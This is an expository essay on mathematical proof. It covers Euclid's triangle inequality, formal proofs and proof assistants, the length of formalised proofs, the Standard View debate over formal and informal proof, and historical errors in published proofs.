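# Reasoning and mathematical proof, and why obvious conclusions can be hard to prove

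## Reasoning, informal proof and formal proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a claim from stated assumptions and rules out exceptions. Most mathematical conclusions begin when someone looks at a picture, tries a few examples, notices a similarity to a familiar case or does a rough calculation. Such conclusions are often right, but some took decades to prove and others turned out to be false. This raises the question of what a proof adds when nobody doubts the conclusion.

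### Proving what everyone can see

Proposition 20 in the first book of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry textbook of about 300 BC, states that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The Epicureans, followers of the philosopher Epicurus, thought it ridiculous to prove this. Proclus, a fifth-century philosopher, recorded their objection in *The Commentaries of Proclus on the First Book of Euclid's Elements*. They said that even an ass knows the theorem, because an ass at one corner of a triangle will walk to hay at another corner along the side that joins them, not round by the other two. Their more serious charge was that demanding proof of evident things is as ignorant as believing obscure things without question.

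Proclus granted that the theorem is plain to the senses. But he replied that a person can see that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third without knowing how this comes about, just as everyone can feel that fire warms but it takes science to find out how. The comparison is imperfect, because fire's warmth has a physical cause, while the theorem follows from simpler facts. Geometry can show which facts these are, as Euclid's proof does.

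Take a triangle ABC. Extend the side BA beyond A to a point D, so that AD is as long as AC, and draw the line DC. Triangle ADC has two equal sides, so its angles at D and C are equal (Proposition 5). The angle BCD contains the angle ACD, so it is larger than the angle at D. In any triangle the larger angle is opposite the longer side (Proposition 19), so DB is longer than BC. Since DB is as long as BA and AC together, BA and AC together are longer than BC.

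Anyone who accepts Propositions 5 and 19 must now accept Proposition 20, so anyone who doubts it has to question those two propositions or the assumptions behind them. The theorem can fail on a globe, where arcs of great circles play the part of straight lines. Suppose two towns lie on the equator ten degrees apart, and a third lies just north of the midpoint between them. If the side joining the first two runs the long way round the earth, it covers 350 degrees, while the other two sides together cover little more than ten. The theorem fails here because some of what Euclid relied on, such as there being only one straight line between two points, is false on a globe.

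In *The Thirteen Books of Euclid's Elements*, Heath (1925) also cites the eighteenth-century geometer Robert Simson's reason for proving obvious statements, which is that mathematicians should not add axioms unnecessarily. If every obvious statement could be an axiom, nobody would know which ones the rest of geometry needs.

How hard the proof is depends heavily on the starting point. Deakin (2013), in *Proving the glaringly obvious*, tried the same theorem with coordinates, where each length is the square root of a sum of squares. His pencil-and-paper attempt became so messy that he turned to computer algebra software. After he squared twice to remove the roots, the claim reduced to the statement that the square of a certain expression in the six coordinates is never negative. That is true of any square, so the theorem holds, but hardly anyone would call the theorem obvious in this form.

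### From conjecture to proof

An axiom is a statement assumed without proof as a starting point for a theory. A theorem is a statement proved from the axioms. A conjecture is a precise mathematical claim that nobody has proved or disproved. A heuristic argument makes a claim likely but does not rule out exceptions. The simplest kind is a series of examples in which the claim holds.

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose. It aims to exclude every exception and convince a competent reader, but it leaves out routine steps. Euclid's proofs are informal in this sense, as are nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks. A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an artificial language. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check the whole list.

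A counting problem shows how a heuristic argument, unlike a proof, can lead to a false conclusion. The problem is to count the regions inside a circle when straight chords join every pair of points marked on it and no three chords cross at the same spot. One point gives 1 region, two points give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Six points give 31 regions, not the 32 expected from the natural conjecture that each new point doubles the count.

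The following informal proof gives the right number of regions for any number of points. Start with the empty circle, which is one region, and draw the chords one at a time. A new chord that crosses k earlier chords has k + 1 pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, so the chord adds k + 1 regions. The final number of regions is therefore 1, plus the number of chords, plus the number of crossings. Each pair of points gives one chord. Each set of four points gives one crossing, because the points form a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross once, and any crossing comes from the four ends of its two chords. Six points have 15 pairs and 15 sets of four, so they give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 regions. Ten points give 256, whereas doubling would give 512.

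The proof also explains why the total doubles with each added point only up to five points. With n points, the total is the sum of the first five entries in the row of Pascal's triangle that adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. With five points or fewer, the row has at most five entries, so the total is a power of two. With six points, the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and leaving out the sixth entry gives 31 instead of 32. The condition about crossings also matters. Six evenly spaced points form a regular hexagon, whose three long diagonals meet at the centre, and the total falls to 30.

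Even this proof leaves the reader to see that a piece of chord running across a region cuts it into exactly two parts. The regions here are convex, so the step is safe and few readers would ask for more, but a formal proof would have to justify it.

### A complete formal proof

The sum 2 + 2 = 4 is small enough for a formal proof in full. The language needs the symbol 0, the symbol S for "the successor of" (the next number after), the signs + and =, brackets, and letters that stand for any number. The numeral 1 is short for S0, 2 for SS0, 3 for SSS0 and 4 for SSSS0. Two axioms define addition recursively, which means that they reduce each sum to a simpler one:

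- Axiom 1: x + 0 = x
- Axiom 2: x + Sy = S(x + y)

There are two rules. Substitution lets us copy an earlier line with a particular expression in place of a letter throughout. If an earlier line has the form s = t, replacement lets us copy another line with t in place of s.

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 0 = x | Axiom 1 |
| 2 | x + Sy = S(x + y) | Axiom 2 |
| 3 | SS0 + 0 = SS0 | Substitution in line 1: SS0 for x |
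| 4 | SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0) | Substitution in line 2: SS0 for x, 0 for y |
| 5 | SS0 + S0 = SSS0 | Replacement in line 4, using line 3 |
| 6 | SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) | Substitution in line 2: SS0 for x, S0 for y |
| 7 | SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 | Replacement in line 6, using line 5 |

Line 7 is 2 + 2 = 4 without abbreviations, and line 5 is 2 + 1 = 3. A program can check the table just by comparing strings of symbols.

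The same method proves 2 + 3 = 5, 3 + 2 = 5 and every other particular sum. It does not prove that a + b = b + a for all numbers, although no one doubts it, because each pair of numbers would need its own proof and there are infinitely many pairs. The general statement requires a further principle, induction. If a statement holds for 0, and whenever it holds for a number it also holds for that number's successor, then it holds for every number.

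With induction, the proof takes three stages. The first shows that 0 + b = b. This holds when b is 0, by Axiom 1. If it holds for b, then 0 + Sb = S(0 + b) = Sb, so it holds for the successor of b. The second stage shows that Sa + b = S(a + b). When b is 0, both sides equal Sa. If the equation holds for b, then Sa + Sb = S(Sa + b) = SS(a + b) = S(a + Sb). The third stage proves the claim itself, a + b = b + a. When b is 0, a + 0 = a = 0 + a, by Axiom 1 and the first stage. If a + b = b + a, then a + Sb = S(a + b) = S(b + a) = Sb + a, where the last step uses the second stage.

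No argument can prove a + b = b + a from the two axioms of addition without induction, as an artificial number system shows. Add two extra objects, p and q, to the ordinary numbers, and let each be its own successor. Ordinary numbers add as usual. If the right-hand term of a sum is p or q, the sum equals that term. If only the left-hand term is p or q, the sum equals the left-hand term. Both axioms of addition hold in this system, and so does everything that follows from them by substitution and replacement. But p + q = q and q + p = p, so a + b = b + a does not follow from the two axioms. Induction excludes objects like p and q, given the usual axioms that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. Zero is not its own successor, and if a number is not its own successor then neither is the next one, so by induction no number is its own successor.

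The conclusion seems to need no argument because people who picture the counting numbers never think of p and q. Conversely, a theorem sometimes covers more than its discoverers had in mind. *Formal vs informal proof*, a text from Trinity College Dublin, gives the example of projective geometry, which mathematicians first developed for perspective drawing. It is now used mainly in areas such as error-correcting codes, where a "line" has only finitely many points. The theorems still hold there because their proofs never relied on the intuition that a line must be infinite.

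### Proof assistants and kernels

Hardly anyone writes long formal proofs symbol by symbol. People use proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle/HOL or HOL Light, which are programs for writing formal proofs and checking them. The user states a theorem in the program's language and gives instructions, for instance to use induction on b or to simplify an expression with an earlier result. The software expands these instructions into elementary inferences. A small part of it, the kernel, checks each inference against the fixed rules and rejects any that does not fit. Mistakes elsewhere in the software therefore do little harm, because the kernel rejects the faulty steps they produce. Users still have to trust the kernel, which can have bugs of its own. Hales explains in *The Jordan Curve Theorem, Formally and Informally* (2007) that such systems derive even 1 + 1 = 2 from the basic principles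 of arithmetic rather than relying on the computer chip to add.

Formalisation, the translation of a statement or an informal proof into the language of a proof assistant, still requires judgement. The kernel checks the proof of the formal statement, but it cannot check statement fidelity, that is, whether the formal statement means the same as the informal claim. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a Lean project on mathematics from quantum physics in which some proofs were formally valid but their statements no longer matched the intended ones. The project relied on human reviewers to catch these mismatches. Formal methods still rely on intuition, but they confine it to what *Formal vs informal proof* calls a "tightly defined core".

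### How much longer formal proofs are

According to a thesis called the Standard View, an informal proof is correct only if someone can turn it into a formal one, however much work that would take in practice. The most famous figures for the amount of work are too high.

In *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. On page 379 of the first volume they remark that 1 + 1 = 2 will follow once they have defined addition. They complete the proof on page 86 of the second volume and add that the result is "occasionally useful" (Rauner Library, *Occasionally Useful*, 2012). Blackwell (2011), in *The Wit and Humour of Principia Mathematica*, identifies the proposition as number 110.643 and quotes a 1965 interview in which Russell counted the remark among the very few jokes he had allowed himself in the book.

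As a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2011) argued, Whitehead and Russell probably spent the more than 300 pages often attributed to their proof of 1 + 1 = 2 on general background and reached that result as an afterthought. A proof of 1 + 1 = 2 takes five lines with the axioms and rules in the table above, but that system assumes numbers and addition, which Whitehead and Russell had to construct from logic.

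A group of mostly French mathematicians, writing as Nicolas Bourbaki, defined the number 1 in their set theory using abbreviated notation. They estimated that the definition would take several tens of thousands of symbols to write in full. Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, calculated that it would take 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, together with more than a trillion links between them, which would fill over a million 1,000-page books.

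Formulas grow so quickly because of how Bourbaki expresses "there exists". The system has an operator that forms the expression "some object x such that R", where R is a formula about x. To state that such an x exists, Bourbaki replaces each x in R with this whole expression, so each replacement adds another copy of R. Mathias takes a formula of 50 symbols in which x occurs twice and y five times. Adding "there exists a y" increases the length to 300 symbols and the occurrences of x to twelve. Then adding "there exists an x" increases the length to 3,900. Adding the two phrases in the opposite order gives a formula with the same meaning but only 2,400 symbols.

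Bourbaki's 1970 edition defines the ordered pair instead of treating it as a basic notion, which raises the length of "1" to about 2.4 × 10^54 symbols. Solovay (1998) computed the lengths for both editions by program, correcting Mathias's earlier estimate of 2 × 10^73 for the 1970 edition. But Mathias also gives a different definition of 1 in the same language that needs only 176 symbols. The huge lengths therefore reflect an unlucky choice of notation much more than the difficulty of the number 1.

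A more useful measure is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of its informal original. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath project was an early attempt to write mathematics in a language that a computer could check. He found that even very careful textbook prose became perhaps 10 or 20 times longer in Automath, and he claimed that this factor stayed constant throughout a book. Wiedijk (2012), in *The "de Bruijn factor"*, made the idea exact by comparing compressed files, so that long names and blank spaces would not distort the result. His cases range from 0.44, for a page of number theory, to 8.8, for a page of topology, and most lie between 3 and 4.1. He suggested that the factor comes out at around four because people apparently choose texts that suit their software, so he did not treat it as a law of nature.

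A recent case supports that caution. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised a one-page proof about families of sets and obtained a factor below 1, even though they spelled out an argument that the original had omitted. The comparison slightly favours the formal version, since the original file includes a literature review and a bibliography. They also had good automation, and an existing library already contained the background theory. The factor does not include the work of building that library, much as the last few lines of the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 in *Principia* do not include the work in its first volume.

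The factor can be much larger where the background is missing. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported factors of around 1,000 for proofs about Turing machines, the idealised computers of complexity theory, using language models to write the formal code. This is one person's report, and another commenter thought that heavy use of AI inflates the code more than the subject does. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to build Lean theories from the literature on finite simple groups, offers firmer evidence against a constant factor. Two one-page sections of the same source came to 5,034 and 103,572 lines of Lean. These counts include supporting material, and some of the gap may reflect how the project divided up the arguments, but a ratio of more than twenty to one is still hard to reconcile with de Bruijn's claim.

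Some parts of a proof grow more than others when formalized. In the *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* project, algebraic arguments usually grew by a small factor, while arguments about spectra that needed new supporting results could grow tenfold. Much of the growth consists of small statements that a human author would not think to label. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) compares the informal and Lean proofs of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in additive combinatorics. The informal proof has seventeen labelled results in about 13,000 words, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Even when the count includes the informal proof's numbered formulas and prose definitions, the Lean version has roughly nine declarations for each informal item.

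Readers fill in these small statements without noticing that they are missing. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) reports that even the most obvious steps had to go into the code, which made simple proofs tedious. It also warns that omitting such steps has left subtle mistakes scattered through the published literature, some of which may take decades to find. Until recently, the labour was a strong reason not to formalise proofs. In September 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, since AI can generate it. One reader replied that a person who does not know Lean cannot tell what the generated code has proved.

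## How informal proofs convince, and how they go wrong

A program can check a formal proof without understanding it. A reader of an informal proof has to judge whether the steps the author left out really are routine, usually without writing them down.

### Reading a proof

The following argument is meant to show that there is no largest prime number. Suppose there is one, and call it N. Multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to N and add 1 to get a number M. No number from 2 to N divides M. Therefore M is prime. But M is larger than N, so N was not the largest prime.

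A reader must first work out why no number from 2 to N divides M. Each of them divides the product, so dividing M by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. The next sentence, that M is therefore prime, is harder to justify, and an unsure reader can try small cases. If N is 3, M is 7, which is prime, but if N is 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* uses this argument as an example of a flawed proof because a number can have no factor from 2 to N and still not be prime.

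Most mathematicians would repair the argument instead of rejecting it, because one sentence was wrong but the plan of building a number that no number from 2 to N can divide still works. M has a prime factor because every whole number above 1 has one, a textbook result that readers normally take on trust. Since no number from 2 to N divides M, that factor is larger than N. For 121 it is 11.

A determined reader could defend the sentence as it stands. If N were the largest prime, every number above 1 would have a prime factor no larger than N. M has no such factor, which already contradicts the assumption, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that M is prime. So whether the proof contains a mistake depends on which missing step the reader supplies.

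The philosopher Yehuda Rav thought that this kind of work distinguishes informal proofs from formal ones. In a passage quoted in *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2020), he points out that a proof generally states that one thing follows from another without explaining why. Readers supply the explanation from their understanding of the terms and familiarity with the theory. They also have to see what the steps are for. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein and Ashton, 2023) quotes Henri Poincaré's comparison with chess. A spectator who knows only the rules can confirm that each move is legal, but will not know why the player chose it over another legal move.

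Readers also take some things on trust, but mathematicians limit what those things can be. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls this requirement transferability. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) describes it as requiring that a relevant expert become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each of the steps.

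To test whether a large odd number is prime, a computer can pick smaller numbers at random and do a short calculation with each. If the large number is not prime, at least three-quarters of the possible picks will reveal this, so it has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of passing fifty random picks. The risk of error is far lower than for most long proofs. But a second expert who reads the list of fifty picks has to trust that the author drew them at random, rather than choosing fifty that reveal nothing. Readers of an ordinary proof don't need this kind of trust, provided they are willing to check the results it cites as well.

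Few readers check a proof in full, so the checking is spread over many people. Aberdein (2020), in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*, describes an account by Catarina Dutilh Novaes in which a prover puts forward an argument and a sceptic asks searching but fair questions. Collaborators can play the sceptic before publication, referees during it, and mathematicians who want to use the result afterwards. Authors also do some of the checking when they write up a result. Michael Barany and Donald MacKenzie, quoted by Aberdein, found that every researcher they interviewed had stories of conclusions that failed at this stage or turned out to be wrong later, sometimes after a journal had accepted the paper.

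### The Standard View and its versions

On the Standard View, people who agree that a proof is correct are agreeing, whether they know it or not, that a formal proof exists. In Avigad's version, an informal statement is a theorem if and only if its formal counterpart has a formal proof, and a correct informal proof can become a formal one "with enough work".

Avigad describes how someone might challenge a proof by asking how its author defines a term or why a claim follows. Each answer may prompt another question, but if the proof is correct and its author is capable enough, the questions must eventually reach inferences that everyone accepts. A formal system specifies those inferences. Most mathematicians could not list the axioms of any such system, but Avigad does not think this matters. He compares formal foundations to the basement of a building, which people visit only when something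 goes wrong.

Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, sets a stricter standard, on which a proof is rigorous if and only if someone can routinely translate it into a formal proof. He traces the idea to Bourbaki, who held that doubts about a mathematical text are ultimately doubts about whether one can translate it unambiguously into a formal language. On Hamami's account, mathematicians learn patterns of inference along with theorems, and the wording of a proof prompts them to expand each step into smaller ones they recognise. This is plausible for a single step but fits less well with the formalisation projects described above, which often needed new supporting results and much judgement.

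According to Weatherall and Wolfson, Avigad would prefer a weaker word than "translated", because producing the formal proof may involve filling gaps and correcting errors. That is more realistic, but it makes the view less definite. If the formaliser may correct errors, then the argument about primes passes, and a much worse argument might also pass if the formaliser is a good enough mathematician. The Standard View needs a limit on how much repair is allowed, which the phrase "with enough work" does not provide.

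Jody Azzouni holds that an informal proof indicates to other mathematicians that a formal proof exists, but need not contain the information required to write one. He thinks mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct because the correct ones are those that successfully indicate a formal proof. Avigad sees a tension between treating formal proofs as the public standard of correctness and denying that anyone needs to be able to produce one in order to know a theorem. Azzouni therefore has to explain how an informal proof can be a reliable sign of something its readers never see. He answers that mathematicians reason with "inference packages", which let them bypass the formal detail, but Avigad regards this as only the beginning of an explanation.

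Aberdein (2019), in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations*, isolates the weakest claim in this family, the Formalizability Thesis, that for every proof there is a formal proof. Nobody has to know the formal proof or be able to find it, and it need not resemble the original. Hardly anyone in the debate rejects the thesis. Even Weatherall and Wolfson, among the sharpest critics of the Standard View, doubt that anybody could produce an accepted proof that no formal system could accommodate. The disagreement is over whether the formal proof makes the informal one correct, and whether it has anything to do with why people believe the theorem.

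Avigad's best evidence comes from people's experience of formalising proofs. They have formalised most undergraduate subjects and some very long research proofs, such as that of the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups. When they hit a problem, they treat it as an error or omission in the original proof rather than concluding that the proof was correct but impossible to formalise.

*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (Pelc, 2014) argues that formal proofs cannot add to anyone's confidence because they would be too long. Bourbaki's definition of the number 1 is long enough to make this worry understandable, though most of its length came from the notation. Avigad replies that proof assistants have settled the matter by checking formal proofs of complex theorems.

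### Objections to the Standard View

In his best-known objection, Rav imagines a computer that could tell us, with certainty but without proof, whether any mathematical statement is true. As Aberdein (2020) recounts, Rav thought such an oracle would be a "death blow to mathematics", because people would stop having ideas and run out of conjectures. In his view, looking for proofs gives mathematicians much more than certainty, because they invent their methods and concepts along the way.

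This seems right about why people value proofs, although the prediction is doubtful. A mathematician with an oracle would still have to think of questions, and people would want to know the reason for a surprising answer. The thought experiment also does not show what makes a proof correct. Someone who holds the Standard View can agree that a list of true statements would be a poor substitute for mathematics.

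Rav's other argument, which bears more directly on correctness, is that formalisation cuts a proof off from its meaning, so that mathematicians move symbols around instead of reasoning about groups or surfaces. Michael Detlefsen observes that mathematicians present proofs whose rigour becomes clear to their colleagues even though nobody formalises them or could easily see how to. This suggests to him that rigour and formalisation are independent. Avigad agrees that an informal proof conveys something richer than a list of inferences, but he thinks that "meaning" and "understanding" themselves need explaining. If rigour had nothing to do with formalisation, it would be a mystery why rigorous proofs can nearly always be formalised when someone tries.

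Fenner Tanswell raises a different objection, that one informal proof usually has many formalisations. Set theorists have built the number 2 both as {{∅}} and as {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set. A proof about whole numbers can be formalised with either, and the informal text gives no reason to prefer one, so it seems wrong to say that the informal proof indicates a particular formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson report that Avigad thinks this supports his own view. A proof that has one formalisation generally has many, which helps explain how informal proofs can reliably convince us that at least one exists. Tanswell's objection counts against the idea that an informal proof abbreviates one specific formal text, but the Standard View does not depend on that idea.

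*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* makes the objection harder to answer. The Standard View has two readings. On the thin reading, if an informal proof of a theorem is correct, then some formal proof of that theorem exists. On the thick reading, the formal proof must also correspond to that particular informal proof. The thin reading is too weak to distinguish good arguments from bad ones, because even a hopeless argument for a true theorem would satisfy it. For example, Lean users have formally proved that there is no largest prime, but their proof does not show whether the sentence "therefore M is prime" is acceptable in an informal proof.

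The thick reading requires a formal proof to represent the theorem adequately, which includes what this report calls statement fidelity, and to follow the steps of the original argument. An early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, failed the first requirement. Its definition of "prime" accidentally made it impossible for anything to be prime, so although the steps followed the informal proof, the result was an empty statement about numbers that did not exist. Formalisers guard against this by testing a definition on many cases, much as programmers test software. A formal proof can fail the second requirement because a proof assistant's automatic tools may fill in a step in a way that no human reader recognises, or because the library's existing definitions push the formaliser towards a different argument. The evidence that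 a formal proof corresponds to an informal one is therefore partly empirical, and it lacks the deductive certainty that made formal proof attractive.

Avigad's definition partly addresses the first of these difficulties by requiring that competent mathematicians can come to agree that the formal statement expresses the theorem. But it gives no criterion for when a formal proof counts as the same proof as an informal one. This matters whenever a machine finds its own formal proof of a claim that somebody has argued for informally. If the formal statement expresses the claim correctly, the claim is secure, but the informal argument may still be wrong.

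Weatherall and Wolfson make the most general attack, arguing that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean its ability to do the jobs that proofs do in mathematics. It is not sufficient because a program can generate correct proofs of endless uninteresting statements, and because a proof no human can understand contributes little to what mathematicians are trying to achieve. Few defenders of the Standard View would disagree with this, and Avigad in particular holds that understanding and justification belong to the same enterprise.

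They argue that formal correctness is not necessary, partly because no single formal system can be the standard. Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but he used a form of induction that goes beyond it. Avigad can accept this, because his view is relative to a choice of axioms and he thinks mathematicians generally know when they are relying on unusually strong ones.

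Weatherall and Wolfson observe that mathematicians who disagree over a difficult proof look for counterexamples and try the new technique on other problems, but almost never settle the matter by formalising the proof. Formalising a proof used to take years of skilled labour, however, and the habit may change now that AI can write the formal code.

Some errors have turned out to be more useful than most correct proofs. Poincaré once claimed that a test which, roughly speaking, counts the holes in a space is enough to identify the three-dimensional sphere. He later found a space, built from a dodecahedron, that passes the test but is not a sphere. The corrected question became the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century until Grigori Perelman proved it. Poincaré's mistake helped mathematicians discover what is true, but it gave no one a good reason to believe his original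 claim. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that an incorrect proof cannot justify anything by itself, but say that the value lies in the whole process of finding and assessing arguments. A defender of the Standard View can accept this claim too, because the claim leaves open what makes the final argument correct.

A dispute remains over which standard comes first. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that logic is a mathematical theory of how mathematicians reason, and that logicians designed formal systems to fit proofs mathematicians already accepted. On their view, calling a proof wrong because it cannot be formalised is like accusing Mercury of a mistake because its orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions. The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians, unlike planets, can make mistakes. Still, Weatherall and Wolfson are probably right about the history. Mathematicians accepted Euclid's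 proofs for two thousand years before anyone had a formal system, and would have discarded a system that rejected most of them. Formal proof can still have authority today, because people can design a standard to fit their practice and then use it to correct that practice. The two standards agree in almost every known case, so it is hard to find an example that would settle the dispute.

### Why long proofs are not hopeless

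Avigad thinks the most serious problem for the Standard View is reliability. A single wrong inference stops a sequence of statements from being a formal proof, so it is unclear how fallible readers can be confident that thousands of inferences are all correct.

The worry that small chances of error add up over a long proof goes back to David Hume. Suppose that a proof has n steps and that a reader judges each one correctly with probability r, independently of the others. The probability of judging them all correctly is rⁿ. If r is 99.9%, this probability falls below 50% after 693 steps and is about 37% after 1,000. Avigad uses a reliability of 99% per step, which gives about 37% after 100 steps, less than 14% after 200 and less than 2% after 400. To be 99% sure of judging all 1,000 steps correctly, a reader could misjudge only about one step in 100,000. Informal proofs seem to make the problem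 worse, because they spell out less for the reader to check and rely on other proofs that may contain errors.

Yet theorems with long proofs clearly fail less than two-thirds of the time. Avigad attributes this to the ways mathematicians make their arguments robust, so that a small error seldom matters. For example, the fourth sentence of the proof about primes is wrong on the natural reading, but it can be fixed in one line and the conclusion still holds.

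Suppose that each of the 1,000 steps is still 99.9% likely to be right and, purely for illustration, that a competent reader could repair 99 out of 100 errors on the spot. Then only one step in 100,000 contains a fatal error, and the chance that the whole proof has none is about 99%. Hume's calculation gives only the chance that every step is right, but a reader usually wants to know whether the argument can be made to work.

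Avigad also connects reliability with qualities that mathematicians admire in a proof, such as a clear plan or an illuminating concept. He argues that these qualities help people recognise when a formal proof exists. The region-counting proof in the previous section is an example. A reader who understands that each crossing adds one region can predict the totals for small numbers of points and compare them with drawings. This check would expose a slip in the formula even if the reader had skipped the sentence that contained it.

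The calculation also assumes that a proof is a single chain, but there are often several routes to the same claim. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, point out how much this can help. If each of 200 steps has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a single chain of them has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error. If the steps instead form two independent 100-step arguments for the same conclusion, the chance that both contain an error is less than 1%.

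To see whether real proofs have this kind of structure, Viteri and DeDeo turned 48 proofs from the proof assistant Coq into networks that link each claim to the claims it depends on. They added four human works: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In most of these networks, a few claims support very many others, and the claims form tightly connected clusters.

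They then modelled how belief would spread through such a network. In the model, a claim becomes more credible if the claims it rests on are credible, and also if the claims that follow from it are. *Principia Mathematica* is an example of the second case. Nobody became surer that 1 + 1 = 2 by reading Whitehead and Russell's proof, but the fact that their axioms led to 1 + 1 = 2 was some reason to trust the axioms.

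In the model, confidence jumps from uncertainty to near certainty across most of the network when the assumed reliability of each step passes a certain point, rather than growing gradually. With an error rate of 1% per step, the average degree of belief in the final theorem was at least 0.93 for every Coq proof and above 0.999 for many. The network for the four colour theorem has 12,407 claims and reached 0.989. If the proof depended on every one of those claims being right, with the same error rate for each, its chance of being free of errors would be about one in 10⁵⁴.

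The clusters also help because a reader can become confident in one part of a proof while still doubting another. But if belief in the conclusion outweighs the step-by-step reasoning by too much, the model's overall certainty falls, because everything then depends on the conclusion and even excellent axioms cannot remove a doubt about it.

This study shows that the structure of proofs could produce confidence that looks justified, under certain assumptions about how people form beliefs, although no mathematicians took part. The same mechanism can spread confidence in something false, and Viteri and DeDeo say that disbelief can spread through the network as easily as belief. The model therefore helps explain why mathematicians feel sure of long proofs, but whether they are right to feel sure depends on how independent their reasons are. If a reader has misunderstood a definition, the mistake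 affects every argument that uses it, and a second reader who learned the definition from the same textbook may not notice.

### Errors that readers missed

Published proofs sometimes contain serious errors, and a few have lasted for decades. In 1910 the German mathematician Max Dehn published a proof of what became known as Dehn's lemma. The lemma concerns a loop of wire in space with a soap film stretched across it. The film may pass through itself, but not near the wire. According to the lemma, the same wire can then also hold a film that never passes through itself.

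The obvious approach is to remove the crossings one at a time. Where two sheets of the film cross along a curve, you can cut both sheets along it and rejoin the edges so that the sheets turn away from each other. This is easy to picture for a single simple crossing. It is harder to do for every possible arrangement of crossings and still have a single disc at the end, because cutting and rejoining can turn a disc into some other surface. Dehn thought he had managed it in 1910, but Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in the argument in 1929. Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1956. He moved the problem into a series of larger spaces in which the film crosses itself less, removed the crossings there and worked back to the original space.

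Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years, but the theorem, like Dehn's lemma, turned out to be true. These cases suggest that mathematicians' conclusions may be more reliable than their proofs, but in other cases the theorem was false. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a proof of a theorem which implies, roughly, that a number must be an nth power if it is one modulo almost every prime. George Whaples later published another proof, and in 1948 Shianghao Wang found a counterexample to the theorem.

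The number 16 shows how Grunwald's theorem fails. It is not the eighth power of any whole number or fraction, because 1⁸ is 1 and 2⁸ is 256. Yet for every prime p, some eighth power leaves the same remainder as 16 when divided by p. For 7 the remainder is 2, and 3⁸ = 6,561 also leaves 2. This happens because x⁸ − 16 factorises as (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2), and for every prime p, some whole number x makes at least one of these factors divisible by p. The theorem holds except in a special family of cases involving powers of 2, the sort of exception a general argument can miss. Both of the theorem's two proofs were wrong, so a second proof does not guarantee that a result is true.

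Errors can also go unnoticed in the parts of a proof that an author calls routine. In another 1933 paper, Kurt Gödel proved that a mechanical method can settle every formula in a certain class. In the final sentence, he added that the same proof would work for formulas that also contain an equals sign. In the mid-1960s, Stål Aanderaa showed that the proof does not work for these formulas, and in the 1980s, Warren Goldfarb showed that no such method exists for the larger class.

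Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described a mistake in his own work. In the early 1990s he wrote a paper that became part of the groundwork for motivic cohomology, a theory that applies ideas from topology to the solutions of algebraic equations. Groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work for years. In 1999 and 2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma in its original form. He proved a weaker, more complicated version, which was enough for all the applications.

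Voevodsky's explanation was that hardly anyone will check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments that people know to be correct. There had already been a similar case in his field, where a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch relied on an incorrect lemma. Replacing the lemma took thirty pages of complex argument, which mathematicians needed many years to accept. The experience led Voevodsky to take up proof assistants, which check a proof the same way no matter who wrote it.

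His explanation raises a problem for the more optimistic accounts of how proofs convince. Familiar patterns and a sensible plan let an expert read a proof quickly, but they also let the error go unnoticed. Everyone at the seminars had the same reasons for not looking closely, so the seminars did not count as independent checks. However, the applications still held once he had found the weaker lemma, as Avigad's emphasis on robustness would suggest.

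Cases like these don't show what share of published proofs are wrong, because they include only the errors that somebody found, and there is no matching count of proofs that passed an equally careful check. To measure the rate, experts would have to check every step in a random sample of published proofs, including the results that each one cites. They would also have to decide what to count, since a misprint, a gap that takes a line to fill and a false theorem are different kinds of error.

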